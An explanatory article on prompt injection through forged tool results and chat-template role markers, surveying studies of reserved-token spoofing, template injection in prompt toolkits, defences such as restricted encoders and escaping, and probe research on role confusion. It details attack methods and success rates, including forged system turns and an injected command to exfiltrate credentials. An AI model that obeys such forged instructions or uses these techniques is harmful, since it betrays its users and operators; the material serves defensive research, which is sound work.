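# Fake execution contexts and simulated tool use in prompt injection

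## How a tool result reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, run code or look anything up by itself. When a coding assistant or chatbot appears to do so, software around the model does the work and passes the result back as text. Anyone else who can add text to the model's input can write something that looks much the same, such as a statement that a script has finished or a notice that seems to come from the system running the model. Such prompts create a fake execution context. They matter most as a form of prompt injection, in which text from a less trusted source gets a model to act against the instructions of its user or operator.

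Prompt injection now occurs outside the laboratory. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 of them. It also lists working exploits against commercial products, including one that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. The scan and the list of exploits cover injections of every kind and do not show how many relied on pretending that a program had run.

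### Tokens, roles and templates

Before text reaches a language model, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes this sequence of numbers and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window, and text outside the window has no effect on the reply. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT drops parts of a conversation that has grown too long, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

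A language model receives a conversation as one flat sequence of numbers, so developers use roles to mark who is speaking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how companies turn raw models into assistants, gives the traditional three: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's replies. A chat template then joins the messages into one sequence. In the template Lambert describes, a short script writes an opening marker, the name of the role, a line break, the message and a closing marker. After the last message, the script starts an assistant turn and leaves it empty. The model replies by generating tokens until it generates the closing marker.

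Other model families use different markers, but the principle is the same. Many role markers are reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that developers set aside for structure. Each has its own learned vector (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), which makes these tokens natural for an attacker to imitate.

A raw model learns what role markers mean only through training. Lambert describes an exercise with a model of about one billion parameters. At first, it rambles, repeats the prompt and emits malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops where it should. A role marker is therefore a learned signal, and a standard model has no separate component that checks whether the marker correctly identifies who wrote the text after it.

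### One genuine call

The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools. Suppose a user uploads a file of orders and asks how many rows it has. The developer has already listed the tools in the system message, with a description of each and the format for calling it. The harness adds the user's question, applies the template and sends the sequence to the model.

The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, one that runs commands on the computer) and supplies the command for counting the rows in the file. So far the model has only produced tokens, which have no effect unless a harness reads them.

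The harness finds the call in the model's output and runs the command as it would any other program. The command returns 1,204. A well-built harness logs which command ran, when, and what it returned. The harness then adds a message containing "1,204" to the conversation, labels it as a tool result, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. This time the model answers that the file has 1,204 rows and makes no further call, so the harness shows the answer to the user and stops. Lambert writes out this loop in about ten lines of code.

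The model ran twice here, once to write the call and once to answer, and only the tokens connected the two runs. Even the reasoning that led to the call may be gone. Lambert reports that some systems keep a model's intermediate reasoning between the tool steps of a single turn but typically erase it between turns to save money. The harness presents the remaining transcript to the model as the model's own past.

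According to OpenAI, the application always sets the role of each message in that transcript, and the model only generates content. Developers can also send "assistant" messages that no model generated, for example to show a model what good replies look like. A tool call in the transcript, as well as its result, may therefore be fabricated.

Developers usually leave the tokens of a tool result out of the training loss, the score that training tries to reduce, so that the model does not learn to predict what the external program will return. The loss still covers the model's own words, so the model learns when to call a tool and how to continue from the result.

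### Where templates put the result

Vendors put tool results in different places in the conversation. OpenAI gives them their own role, "tool". A message with this role comes from a program, such as a code interpreter, and follows the assistant message that called the program. In the row-count example, the user's question and the number 1,204 would have different role labels.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a page of instructions for developers, instead describes returning the result in a message whose role is "user". The message contains a "tool_result" block with the identifier of the call it answers, the returned content and, if something went wrong, an error flag. Text that the person typed can follow in the same message, so the block type, rather than the role label, distinguishes that text from the tool result.

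Lambert also shows a third arrangement, for code that a model runs while it is still reasoning. The code and its output both sit inside the assistant's turn, between pairs of tags, so the program's output appears in the middle of the text the model generates.

These labels do not record who wrote the text. OpenAI defines the "user" role as input from end users "or a catch-all for data we want to provide", and users also paste in text that they did not write. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with an email about a productivity article and pastes in the article, with an instruction at the bottom to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. The instruction arrives in a user message, but it came from a web page that the user may not have read to the end.

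Anthropic's interface rejects a request in which typed text comes before the tool results, and it requires each result to directly follow the call it answers. These rules catch badly assembled conversations, but they do not establish that a tool ran, because the developer's program can put any string in the result. A program could return "15 degrees" without consulting a weather service and still satisfy the rules.

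### What the log records and the model receives

Code runs on the harness's computer, and the harness's log records whether it ran. The model receives only text, so it can't see this directly. However convincing a transcript is, if it reports a row count and the log has no entry for that count, nobody counted the rows.

A template turns a list of messages m into a token sequence T(m). This sequence is the model's only input, and from it the model computes P(next token | T(m)), the probability of each possible next token. Suppose that in one history the harness ran the count and got 1,204, and in another somebody typed 1,204 into the place where the result goes. If T gives the same sequence for both, the model computes the same probabilities for both. Training cannot change this, because the input contains nothing that distinguishes the two histories.

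An outsider can rarely write directly into the slot for tool results, so a false report of execution usually arrives in the user's typed text, a web page, or the body of another result. A claimed output is text saying that code ran and returned something when the log contains no matching execution. If its author has also formatted it to look as if the harness supplied it, it is a forged tool result. A false report in any of these places produces a different token sequence from a genuine result. A model could in principle respond to that difference, but whether it does is an empirical question.

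The log can show that a program ran and what it returned, but the result may still be wrong, because the program was compromised or because it counted the header line as a row.

### Direct and indirect injection

Researchers classify prompt injections by how the text reaches the model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, calls an injection direct when the end user of an application supplies the text, and indirect when the text arrives in third-party material, through browsing or another tool. The user is the attacker in a direct injection, working against the developer's rules, but is often the victim in an indirect one, where the attacker is an outsider.

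Damianakis and Psounis formalize this by writing a model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data the model reads, such as retrieved documents and tool results. A direct injection places the attacker's text x in u, and an indirect one places it in some part of d. The attacker looks for the x that makes the desired response most probable. Researchers estimate that probability with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions.

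Both attacks are possible with the file of orders. A user could type that a script has already counted the rows and give a different number. A stranger who can add an order could also write instructions into one of its fields. This second attack is unlikely to work when the user asks for a row count, because the tool returns only a number and the stranger's text stays in the file. If the user instead asks for a summary, and the harness returns the file's contents to the model, the model receives the stranger's instructions too.

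Damianakis and Psounis add that an injection needs a trusted instruction to override, a condition that matters particularly for fake execution. Someone who pretends to have run code in a chat with no system prompt, to get content the model would otherwise refuse, is attempting a jailbreak. A jailbreak is an attack on the model's safety training, though its wording may be identical to that of an injection.

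### The intended order of authority

Wallace and colleagues compare a language model that treats all instructions equally to an operating system in which every instruction runs in kernel mode, with full control over the machine. They propose ranking instructions by source, much as modern operating systems give programs different privileges. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool results. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

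A lower-ranking instruction can still be worth following if it fits the higher-ranking ones. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned, such as a user's request that a car-sales assistant speak Spanish. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never received misaligned instructions. For simplicity, they treated every instruction found during browsing and tool use as misaligned.

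Later schemes have more levels. The table compares the original ranking with OpenAI's current one and with the tiers that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from several vendors' documents.

| Source of the text | Wallace and colleagues | OpenAI | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules of the company that trains the model | not ranked | root | absolute |
| That company's system message | not ranked separately | system | full |
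| Application developer's instructions | highest | developer | high |
| User's message | medium | user | medium |
| Model's earlier output | lower | no authority | low or none |
| Tool result | lowest | no authority | none |

The tiers in the last column are a summary, not a standard. Vendors rank the model's earlier output differently, but tool results are at the bottom of every column. OpenAI's ranking also looks stable, since its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to it in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

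Models follow the order of priority among instructions because of their training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Providers deliberately train models to put higher-ranking instructions first, and ordinary training data has the same effect because the assistant in recorded conversations nearly always does what the system prompt asks. Training makes models more likely to follow the order but doesn't guarantee it. It also makes wrong labels dangerous, because a model that has learned to defer to system messages will tend to defer to any text labeled as one.

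### Commands and reports

The table ranks text by instruction authority, which is how far a model should obey commands in the text. Evidential authority is how far a model should accept the text as a true report, and it can reverse the ranking, so a tool result can rank lowest for instructions and highest for facts. A user who asks for a row count wants the model to prefer the tool's count of 1,204 to its own guess, and probably to the user's own recollection that there were about a thousand.

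Wallace and colleagues give an example in which a model should use information from a web search but ignore a command that came with it. A user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night, and the model runs a search. The first result contains a command to email the conversation to a stranger, and the second gives the score, 121–105. The intended behaviour is to ignore the command and report the score, although both results came through the same tool and had the same lowest privilege level. If somebody had falsified the score and left out the command, the model would have given the user a wrong answer without violating the instruction hierarchy.

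In practice, informing and commanding are harder to separate than the rankings suggest. Anthropic advises developers to include in error messages what the model should try next, such as retrying after 60 seconds. That is an instruction inside a tool result, and a sensible model follows it. OpenAI allowed for such cases in October 2025, when it clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, provided that this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. Judging authority by the user's purpose seems right, but the model still has to decide what that purpose covers.

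A false report can also cause an action without containing a command. In an example from OpenAI, a user mentions their social security number and asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. The model finds a page that recommends checking eligibility at a web address with the number written into it. OpenAI counts visiting that address as blindly following embedded instructions. The model could equally be described as accepting a false statement about where to check eligibility, then doing what the user asked.

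So an attacker can use a forged tool result to give the model either a command or a false belief, and the false belief can work without the model breaking the order of authority. An attacker who wants the file of orders deleted can write a command to delete it and hope that the model obeys. But if the user has already told the model to delete any empty files, the attacker only has to forge a result saying that the file has zero rows.

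## How forged markers turn data into a new turn

The stranger who can add an order to the user's file can disguise a command as a new turn. In one of the order's fields, he writes the characters that end a tool result in the model's chat template, then the characters that open a system or user turn, and then the command. When the harness returns the file's contents, the model's input seems to contain a finished tool result followed by a new message from someone with more authority, even though nobody sent that message and its text is still part of the order.

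### One string, two encodings

Chat templates are supposed to prevent this. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes a design in which only the template can insert reserved tokens. If a user or a tool sends the same characters, the tokenizer breaks them into ordinary tokens, so a model could distinguish a real boundary from a typed one.

By default, a typical tokenizer searches the text for strings on a list of added tokens and replaces each match with its reserved number before splitting the rest into ordinary tokens. It does this everywhere in the prompt, including inside tool results.

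In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. As Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, the tokenizer can encode it as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and both versions decode to exactly the same text. A log that records only text therefore can't be used to tell them apart. The attacker chooses the characters, but the tokenizer runs on the server, so the server's operator determines whether the model receives the reserved token or the ordinary ones.

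Zhan and colleagues tried six markers on vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models. They placed each marker in a user message and in a tool result, and it reached the model as a reserved token every time. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models. With default settings, an attacker could produce a reserved token in all 256 by typing the right string into a user message.

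Engineers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when the company Hugging Face added an option to its software library that can prevent it. The software developer Willison (2024) warned on his blog that many implementations had this flaw. In *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, Ding (2025) compared it to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes a database command, and used it to crash model servers.

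### What a forged template adds

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much more effective an injection becomes when it uses the target's chat template. They compared two versions with the same attacker's words. The plain version put an attention-grabbing sentence in the tool result, followed by an instruction. The forged version wrapped the sentence in system markers and the instruction in user markers. The attacker controlled only the tool result and did not know what the user had asked for.

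They tested nine models on two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives an agent one poisoned tool result and counts the attack as successful if the agent then calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs complete tasks, and they used its banking, travel and Slack (a messaging service) tasks. It counts the attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Across the six models with public templates, the plain attack succeeded on AgentDojo 5.18% of the time on average, and the forged attack 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the averages were 15.13% and 45.90%. The forged attack also disrupted users' tasks. On AgentDojo, Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of these tasks under the plain attack and 35.0% under the forged one.

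The averages hide large differences between models. On InjecAgent, the forged template raised the success rate against GLM-4.5 from 0.0% to 57.3%, but against Grok-2 only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2 gained less because its template has only light separators between roles, so there is less structure to imitate. That explanation fits the AgentDojo results less well, since the rate there rose from 6.1% to 19.3% against Grok-2 and from 0.3% to 20.3% against GLM-4.5.

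An attacker who can forge one turn can also forge a whole conversation. Chang and colleagues generated seven-turn dialogues in which a fake user and a fake assistant discuss the attacker's request and agree to it. This raised the average attack success rate on InjecAgent to 52.33%. On AgentDojo, it raised the success rate against Qwen-3 from 54.8% to 80.5% but lowered it against Kimi-K2 from 29.3% to 13.9%. Another variant ended the injection with a forged fragment of a tool call, as if the agent had already begun to carry out the request. On InjecAgent, this variant beat the basic forged template on all five models whose templates have markers for tool calls, and its success rate reached 72.2% against GLM-4.5.

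The other three models were closed, so Chang and colleagues had to use templates from open-weight ones. A template from OpenAI's open-weight model raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much harder to attack on that benchmark, and most borrowed templates did worse than plain text. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates can't be used as estimates for current models.

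Chang and colleagues also replaced the markers' characters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The success rate against Qwen-3 on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for the plain attack. The reserved tokens may therefore matter, but the replacement changed the text as well as the tokens. The researchers also used hosted models, so they could not see how the provider's tokenizer had encoded the markers.

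### The same text with and without reserved tokens

Zhan and colleagues separated the two by running open-weight models on their own server and supplying the token numbers themselves. They placed a forged block in InjecAgent's tool results. The block closes the tool result, opens a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and then reopens a user turn. They tested two versions with byte-for-byte identical text, one called Reserved, in which the markers are reserved tokens, and one called Split, in which they are ordinary tokens.

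Splitting the markers also lengthens the sequence by between 7 and 33 tokens, and breaking text into unusual pieces can change how a model behaves. The researchers therefore added a control, Matched. It keeps the reserved tokens but cuts up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the sequence is exactly as long as Split. They then define the gap as

Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

where ASR is the attack success rate. With text and length held fixed, Δ is the number of percentage points that the reserved tokens add to the attack.

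On the "direct harm" cases, in which the injected instruction asks the agent to call a harmful tool, the forged block succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 98.2% of the time. Matched succeeded 97.8% of the time, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. Split, which lacks the reserved tokens, succeeded 39.7% of the time, or in roughly 159 of 400 cases, compared with 391 for Matched.

The table gives the direct-harm results for all four main models. In the "plain labels" column, the attacker wrote role names as ordinary words, without template markers.

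| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain labels | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |

On Llama and Seed-OSS, nearly all of a forged template's advantage came from its reserved tokens. Without them, the template did worse than plain labels.

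Qwen3-8B has a small gap because the attack works well with or without the reserved token. Split succeeded in 75.3% of cases, far more often than plain labels, so the text of the markers accounted for most of the attack's success. Much of Split's success depended on the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, Split's success rate fell to 35.8%, while the rates for the versions with reserved tokens rose slightly, and the gap widened to 49.8 points. So without the reserved token, Qwen3-8B often had to reason before concluding that a new turn had begun.

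The size of the gap also depends on what the attacker writes. In one variation, the forged block contained an assistant turn saying that the tool call had succeeded, followed by a user turn with the attacker's instruction. This attack worked about 94% of the time on Qwen3-8B, regardless of how the markers were encoded. On Llama-3.1-8B, it worked every time with reserved tokens and 45.4% of the time without them.

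Zhan and colleagues found that splitting the markers into single characters, which removes the reserved tokens, reduced the share of successful attacks by 54 percentage points. An earlier experiment had seemed to show that reserved tokens did not matter. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the markers the same way on Qwen3-8B, and the probability that the model would make the attacker's call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relied on tag-like syntax. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this near-zero shift on their own cases, but the probability was already almost 100% at the point where the model names a tool, so there was little room to see a fall. Measured the same way, Llama-3.1-8B dropped by about 40 points.

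The gap is smaller in complete agent tasks. Across 409 AgentDojo pairs of a user task and an injected task, it was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. On a separate set of banking tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 19.1% of the time in the Matched version and 6.7% in Split. An agent has more chances to fail in a complete task, including for reasons unrelated to the injection, which limits how much the reserved tokens can raise the attack's success rate.

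### What the model has learned about the marker

Each token enters the model as a learned vector. Zhan and colleagues tested whether the markers' vectors cause the model to treat data as a new turn. They kept the forged sequence unchanged and replaced only the vector at each marker.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original vectors and 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces. It succeeded 96.1% of the time with the vector of a different reserved token and 98.4% with that of one particular ordinary token. The model can therefore act as if a new turn has begun without the exact marker, and even a token with no structural purpose can have this effect. On Qwen3-8B, another reserved token's vector also kept the attack at full strength, but the two replacements made from ordinary tokens did no better than Split.

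This effect probably comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Zhan and colleagues compared three raw models with their tuned versions. They gave each model the beginning of a tool call and subtracted the logit for the user's tool from the logit for the attacker's. Logits are the scores from which a model computes the probability of each next token. They then measured how much this difference grew when the markers were reserved tokens.

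None of the raw models gave the reserved markers a real advantage. The effect was larger after tuning in all three pairs, rising from 0.15 to 7.82 for Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 for Qwen3-8B, and from −2.60 to 0.33 for Seed-OSS-36B. Three pairs are a small sample, though, and the advantage was only modest in the last two tuned models.

Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data. Reserved markers appear there only at real turn boundaries, so a model can learn that the vector reliably means a new turn. This is useful as long as only the template can produce the token, but if a server converts typed markers into that token, an attacker can produce it too.

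### A remedy that misses the tool markers

Operators can set the tokenizer to encode special tokens inside a message as ordinary text. Hugging Face's library has an option for this, which puts a model in the Split condition. On Llama-3.1-8B, it would have cut the success rate of the attack in the table from 98.2% to 39.7%.

The option covers only tokens that a model's configuration file declares "special". Developers usually declare role markers this way, but they often list the markers around tool calls and tool results as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, which the option doesn't cover. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of the configurations, used by 255 of the models, an attacker could still forge reserved tokens of this kind with the option on.

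Yang and colleagues found similar results. With the option on, 56.6% of their 256 tokenizers still let a typed string become a reserved token. The share was 84.7% for Qwen's tokenizers and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Both audits drew on lists of popular models that probably overlap, so they serve more as a check on each other's methods than as two independent samples.

The tokens that the option misses are enough to build a forged tool result. Zhan and colleagues used them to close the current result and open a fake second one containing the attacker's instruction. Across four models, using reserved tokens raised this attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points. The attack still succeeded much less often than the forged system turn, by 18 points on Qwen3-32B and 51 on GLM-4.5, which fits the low rank of tool results. The benchmark counts only whether the agent calls the attacker's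 tool, so it does not measure how often a model would accept false data in a forged result, such as a wrong row count.

### An encoder that cannot produce a marker

Deleting or altering anything in a message that looks like a marker damages legitimate text, such as a bug report or documentation that quotes a chat template. Yang and colleagues instead propose *Nameless Tokenization*, which keeps each control token's number and vector in the vocabulary but gives the encoder for message content no string that maps to that token. The software that applies the template writes the reserved numbers directly, and all message content goes through the restricted encoder.

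Let C be the set of reserved tokens that the template uses, and E(t) the set of tokens that the encoder produces from a text t. The method guarantees that

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t.

With this method, no text can produce a reserved token, however an attacker spells it. Yang and colleagues call the method lossless because every character still reaches the model. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for standard tokenization. On questions about text that contained markers, average accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 8.5% for standard tokenization and 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers.

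The guarantee covers reserved tokens, but an attack can succeed without them. Yang and colleagues put injected text into user messages and measured how often the model repeated a string the attacker requested. When the system message contained only a plain task description, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time under standard tokenization and 92.8% under the new method. Injected text with no markers succeeded 62.4% of the time, so resembling a boundary mattered far more for this attack than containing the reserved token.

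The success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. The new encoder leaves the forged turn inside the user's real message, and the models apparently followed the instruction more readily there than in a separate system turn. The method worked best against forged tool results, whose success rate fell from 33.1% to 7.4%, but only two of the five models had a tool role to forge. Almost all of the improvement came from one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%.

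Adding a sentence to the system message that told the model to treat the user's message as data reduced the success rate of a plain injection on Llama-3.1-8B to 4.1%, but a forged user turn with reserved tokens still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Removing the reserved tokens lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral-3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B followed nearly every injection with or without reserved tokens, whether or not the system message included the warning.

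This helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings about Llama-3.1-8B. Zhan and colleagues found a gap of 58 points, while Yang and colleagues found a gap of 0.3 points using a forged user turn and no warning. Zhan and colleagues placed their injection in a tool result, where the model had reason to ignore instructions, whereas Yang and colleagues used a user message, where the model already tended to follow them. The two teams also counted success differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a reserved token seems to help an attacker most when the surrounding text has little authority of its own, as should be the case for text in a tool result.

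Attackers can also adapt to the defence. Zhan and colleagues encoded every reserved marker as ordinary text, then searched for alternative spellings that contained no reserved token. They chose the best spelling on one set of cases and tested it on another. On Llama-3.1-8B, that spelling succeeded 92.2% of the time, against 98.0% for the best attack with no defence. On GLM-4.5, the rates were 70.4% and 72.0%. Across all four models, the success rate on direct harm was 1.6 to 12.2 points below the undefended rate. Changing the encoder still blocks the simplest forgery with almost no overhead, but an attacker who can run many trials on a copy of the model can recover most of the lost success.

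Yang and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained with ASIDE, a method that represents instructions and data differently inside the model. Forged user and system turns succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. But the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a version without ASIDE.

### Applications that paste text into prompts

Some forgeries happen before any tokenizer runs. Many applications build each prompt from their own template, a fixed text with slots for data such as a customer's email. If the application pastes in the email unchanged, any text in it that resembles a role marker becomes part of the prompt.

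Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building such applications, lets developers write prompts with tags that mark each message and its role. The software then parses the tags and creates a separate message from each one. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) described how text from a variable could insert its own message tags. The rest of the system then treats the forged message as genuine. The chat template gives it real role markers, and a safer tokenizer doesn't help because the reserved tokens come from the template.

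The remedy is escaping, or rewriting characters such as angle brackets so that the parser treats them as plain text. Microsoft (2025) later tightened the encoding rules so that the toolkit raises an error when a developer passes in certain complex data without handling the escaping. Developers can switch off the check for a given variable, but are then responsible for escaping it.

Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied a subtler mistake. Handlebars, a template language that Semantic Kernel supports, has one kind of slot that escapes text for web pages and another that inserts it unchanged. Web escaping rewrites angle brackets but not colons, square brackets or hash signs, so it breaks the role markers of some model families and leaves others intact. A developer who follows the standard advice gets no warning about which markers remain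 intact.

Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four models with seven styles of marker. The effect was clearest in GPT-4o mini, which followed injected instructions to abandon its task in 68% of trials with the unescaped slot and 54% with the escaped one. Escaping reduced the rate from 56% to 12% for one style built from angle brackets, but the rate stayed at 100% for a style built from a role name and a colon. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini followed the instructions more than 90% of the time with both slots, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never followed them.

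These rates don't measure the added effect of reserved tokens, because Rashidi sent each finished prompt as a single user message and the markers arrived as ordinary text. He expects the unescaped slot to be more dangerous on servers that convert markers into reserved tokens, and the Llama-3.1-8B findings for tool results make that plausible. The developer's instructions were also in that user message, so the forged turn did not have to override a genuine system message containing them.

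### A small test on Claude Opus 5

Claude Haiku 4.5's near-perfect record may not extend to other Anthropic models. Fisher posted an informal test of 42 models on the forum LessWrong. In the main set-up, a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model calls a weather tool, and the tool returns the weather along with an instruction to reply with a nonsense phrase. Fisher ran six trials for each model under each condition.

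Fisher found four errors in scoring and design and corrected the results from saved replies. One scoring rule had counted a model as compromised whenever the phrase appeared in its reply, even if the model had quoted it while refusing. The phrase was also obviously a test. Qwen3.5 identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials and complied anyway in 39 of those, and its written reasoning included guesses about what the tester wanted. Some of the compliance may therefore have been an attempt to pass the test.

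Claude Opus 5 never followed the instruction when it appeared in the tool result without markers. It complied in 33% of trials when generic forged markers surrounded the instruction, and in 83% when the markers imitated Llama 3's template. When the request came in a genuine user turn, the model complied all six times, which is appropriate because users may ask for a nonsense phrase.

A 33% success rate in six trials is two successes, which could easily be chance when the comparison is zero. Five out of six is harder to dismiss, but Fisher singled out Opus 5 as the most striking result among 42 models, which makes a lucky run more likely. If the effect is real, it probably doesn't depend on a reserved token, because the more successful markers belonged to another company's model. Opus 5 would then have been responding to text that looked like the start of a user's turn.

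## How models infer who is speaking from style and wording

If Claude Opus 5 did respond to another company's role markers, an attacker may not need the target's own markers, or any at all. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify a speaker mainly by how the text sounds. In their view, a command hidden in a web page works because it reads like something a user would type, even though the template labels it as a tool result. They use the term "role confusion" for this effect, in which text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

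We can't tell from a model's replies alone whether this is right. An agent that obeys a command in a tool result may have mistaken it for a command from the user, or it may have recognized it as tool output and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore looked at what happens inside the model before it replies.

### A probe that learns only from role markers

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector that reflects the token and the text before it. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. For each role r, the probe multiplies the numbers in a hidden state h by learned weights w_r, adds them up, and adds a constant b_r. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

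P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where the sum runs over all the roles k. If the probe predicts roles well on new text, the hidden states contain information about roles, although the model may not use it.

Ordinary dialogue would be poor training data for such a probe because the text between user markers also sounds like a user, with questions and requests, and the text between assistant markers sounds like an assistant. A probe could score perfectly by learning to recognize questions. It would then label a question in a tool result as user text, which would not show how the model treats the markers.

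Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapping each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, assistant and tool. The same words appear under every role, so the probe can learn only from how the markers change the hidden states of the words between them. They left out the markers' own hidden states and added random filler where a template would otherwise have put one role's text later in the sequence than another's.

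They define the Userness of a token t as

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

where h_t is the token's hidden state, usually from a middle layer. Toolness is the same quantity for the tool role. A Userness of 80% means that the probe gives the user role a probability of 80%, not that the model has estimated this probability itself.

The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. With the correct markers, the user's words averaged 74% Userness, and the assistant's words scored 96% on the equivalent measure. When the researchers removed every marker, the figures were 75% and 92%. The probe had learned only from markers, yet it could still identify the roles without them. Text that sounds like a user therefore seems to shift the hidden states in much the same direction as user markers do.

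### User text inside tool markers

In a prompt injection, style and markers conflict. To reproduce this conflict, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations, had each of four models write its own replies to the human messages, and wrapped each entire conversation in tool markers. If the markers determined the probe's reading, Userness would fall to nearly zero and Toolness would rise to nearly 100%. The table shows the results for the users' words.

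| Model | Userness in user markers | Userness in tool markers | Toolness in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness stayed below 20%. The assistant's words scored even higher for their own role, at 85% to 98%. The pattern held across the models' layers, so the markers did not determine the inferred role in later layers either.

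The markers still had some effect. In all four models, putting the users' words inside tool markers lowered Userness by 3 to 12 points and raised Toolness by 6 to 15. Wrapping a whole conversation is also an extreme case, because nothing in the tool result looks like data. In 100 agent attacks that hid a command in a real web page, the command averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. The command still resembled user text more than tool output, but by a much smaller margin.

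In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, a distinctive style outweighed the trace that role markers leave in the hidden states of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations, and that models which resist injections do so by recognizing familiar attacks. On his blog, Willison (2026) read the paper as confirming that models cannot distinguish privileged text from untrusted input. Both statements go further than the measurements. The researchers could train the probe only because markers leave a clear trace in the hidden states of neutral text. A linear probe also misses any information that a weighted sum can't extract, so a model could register the true source of a text in some other form.

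*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) gives some reason to think that models rely on more than style. Researchers varied whether a text was an instruction or data and, separately, whether it appeared plain or in quotation marks. In a Qwen and a Llama model, a linear probe could still distinguish instructions from data when the format no longer indicated which was which. The format features the researchers measured did not explain the result.

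### Stating who is speaking

An attacker can also state who is speaking. Ye and colleagues tested this with 212 templates for hiding one fixed command, which told an agent to send a file of credentials to an outside server. Of these templates, 73 contained a plain statement of the command's source, 42 used headers from 14 other models' chat templates, 67 used altered chat headers, and 30 were controls that gave no information about the speaker. GPT-OSS-20B, acting as an agent with command-line access, had to summarize a Wikipedia page that contained the command in one of these templates.

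The researchers measured the probe's Userness score only on the words of the command, which were the same every time, so differences in the score came from the words around the command. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Templates that presented it as a tool's output clustered near the bottom.

The researchers then ran 1,000 attempts with randomly chosen templates and pages, and grouped them by Userness. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group, and the success rate rose almost steadily to 70% in the highest.

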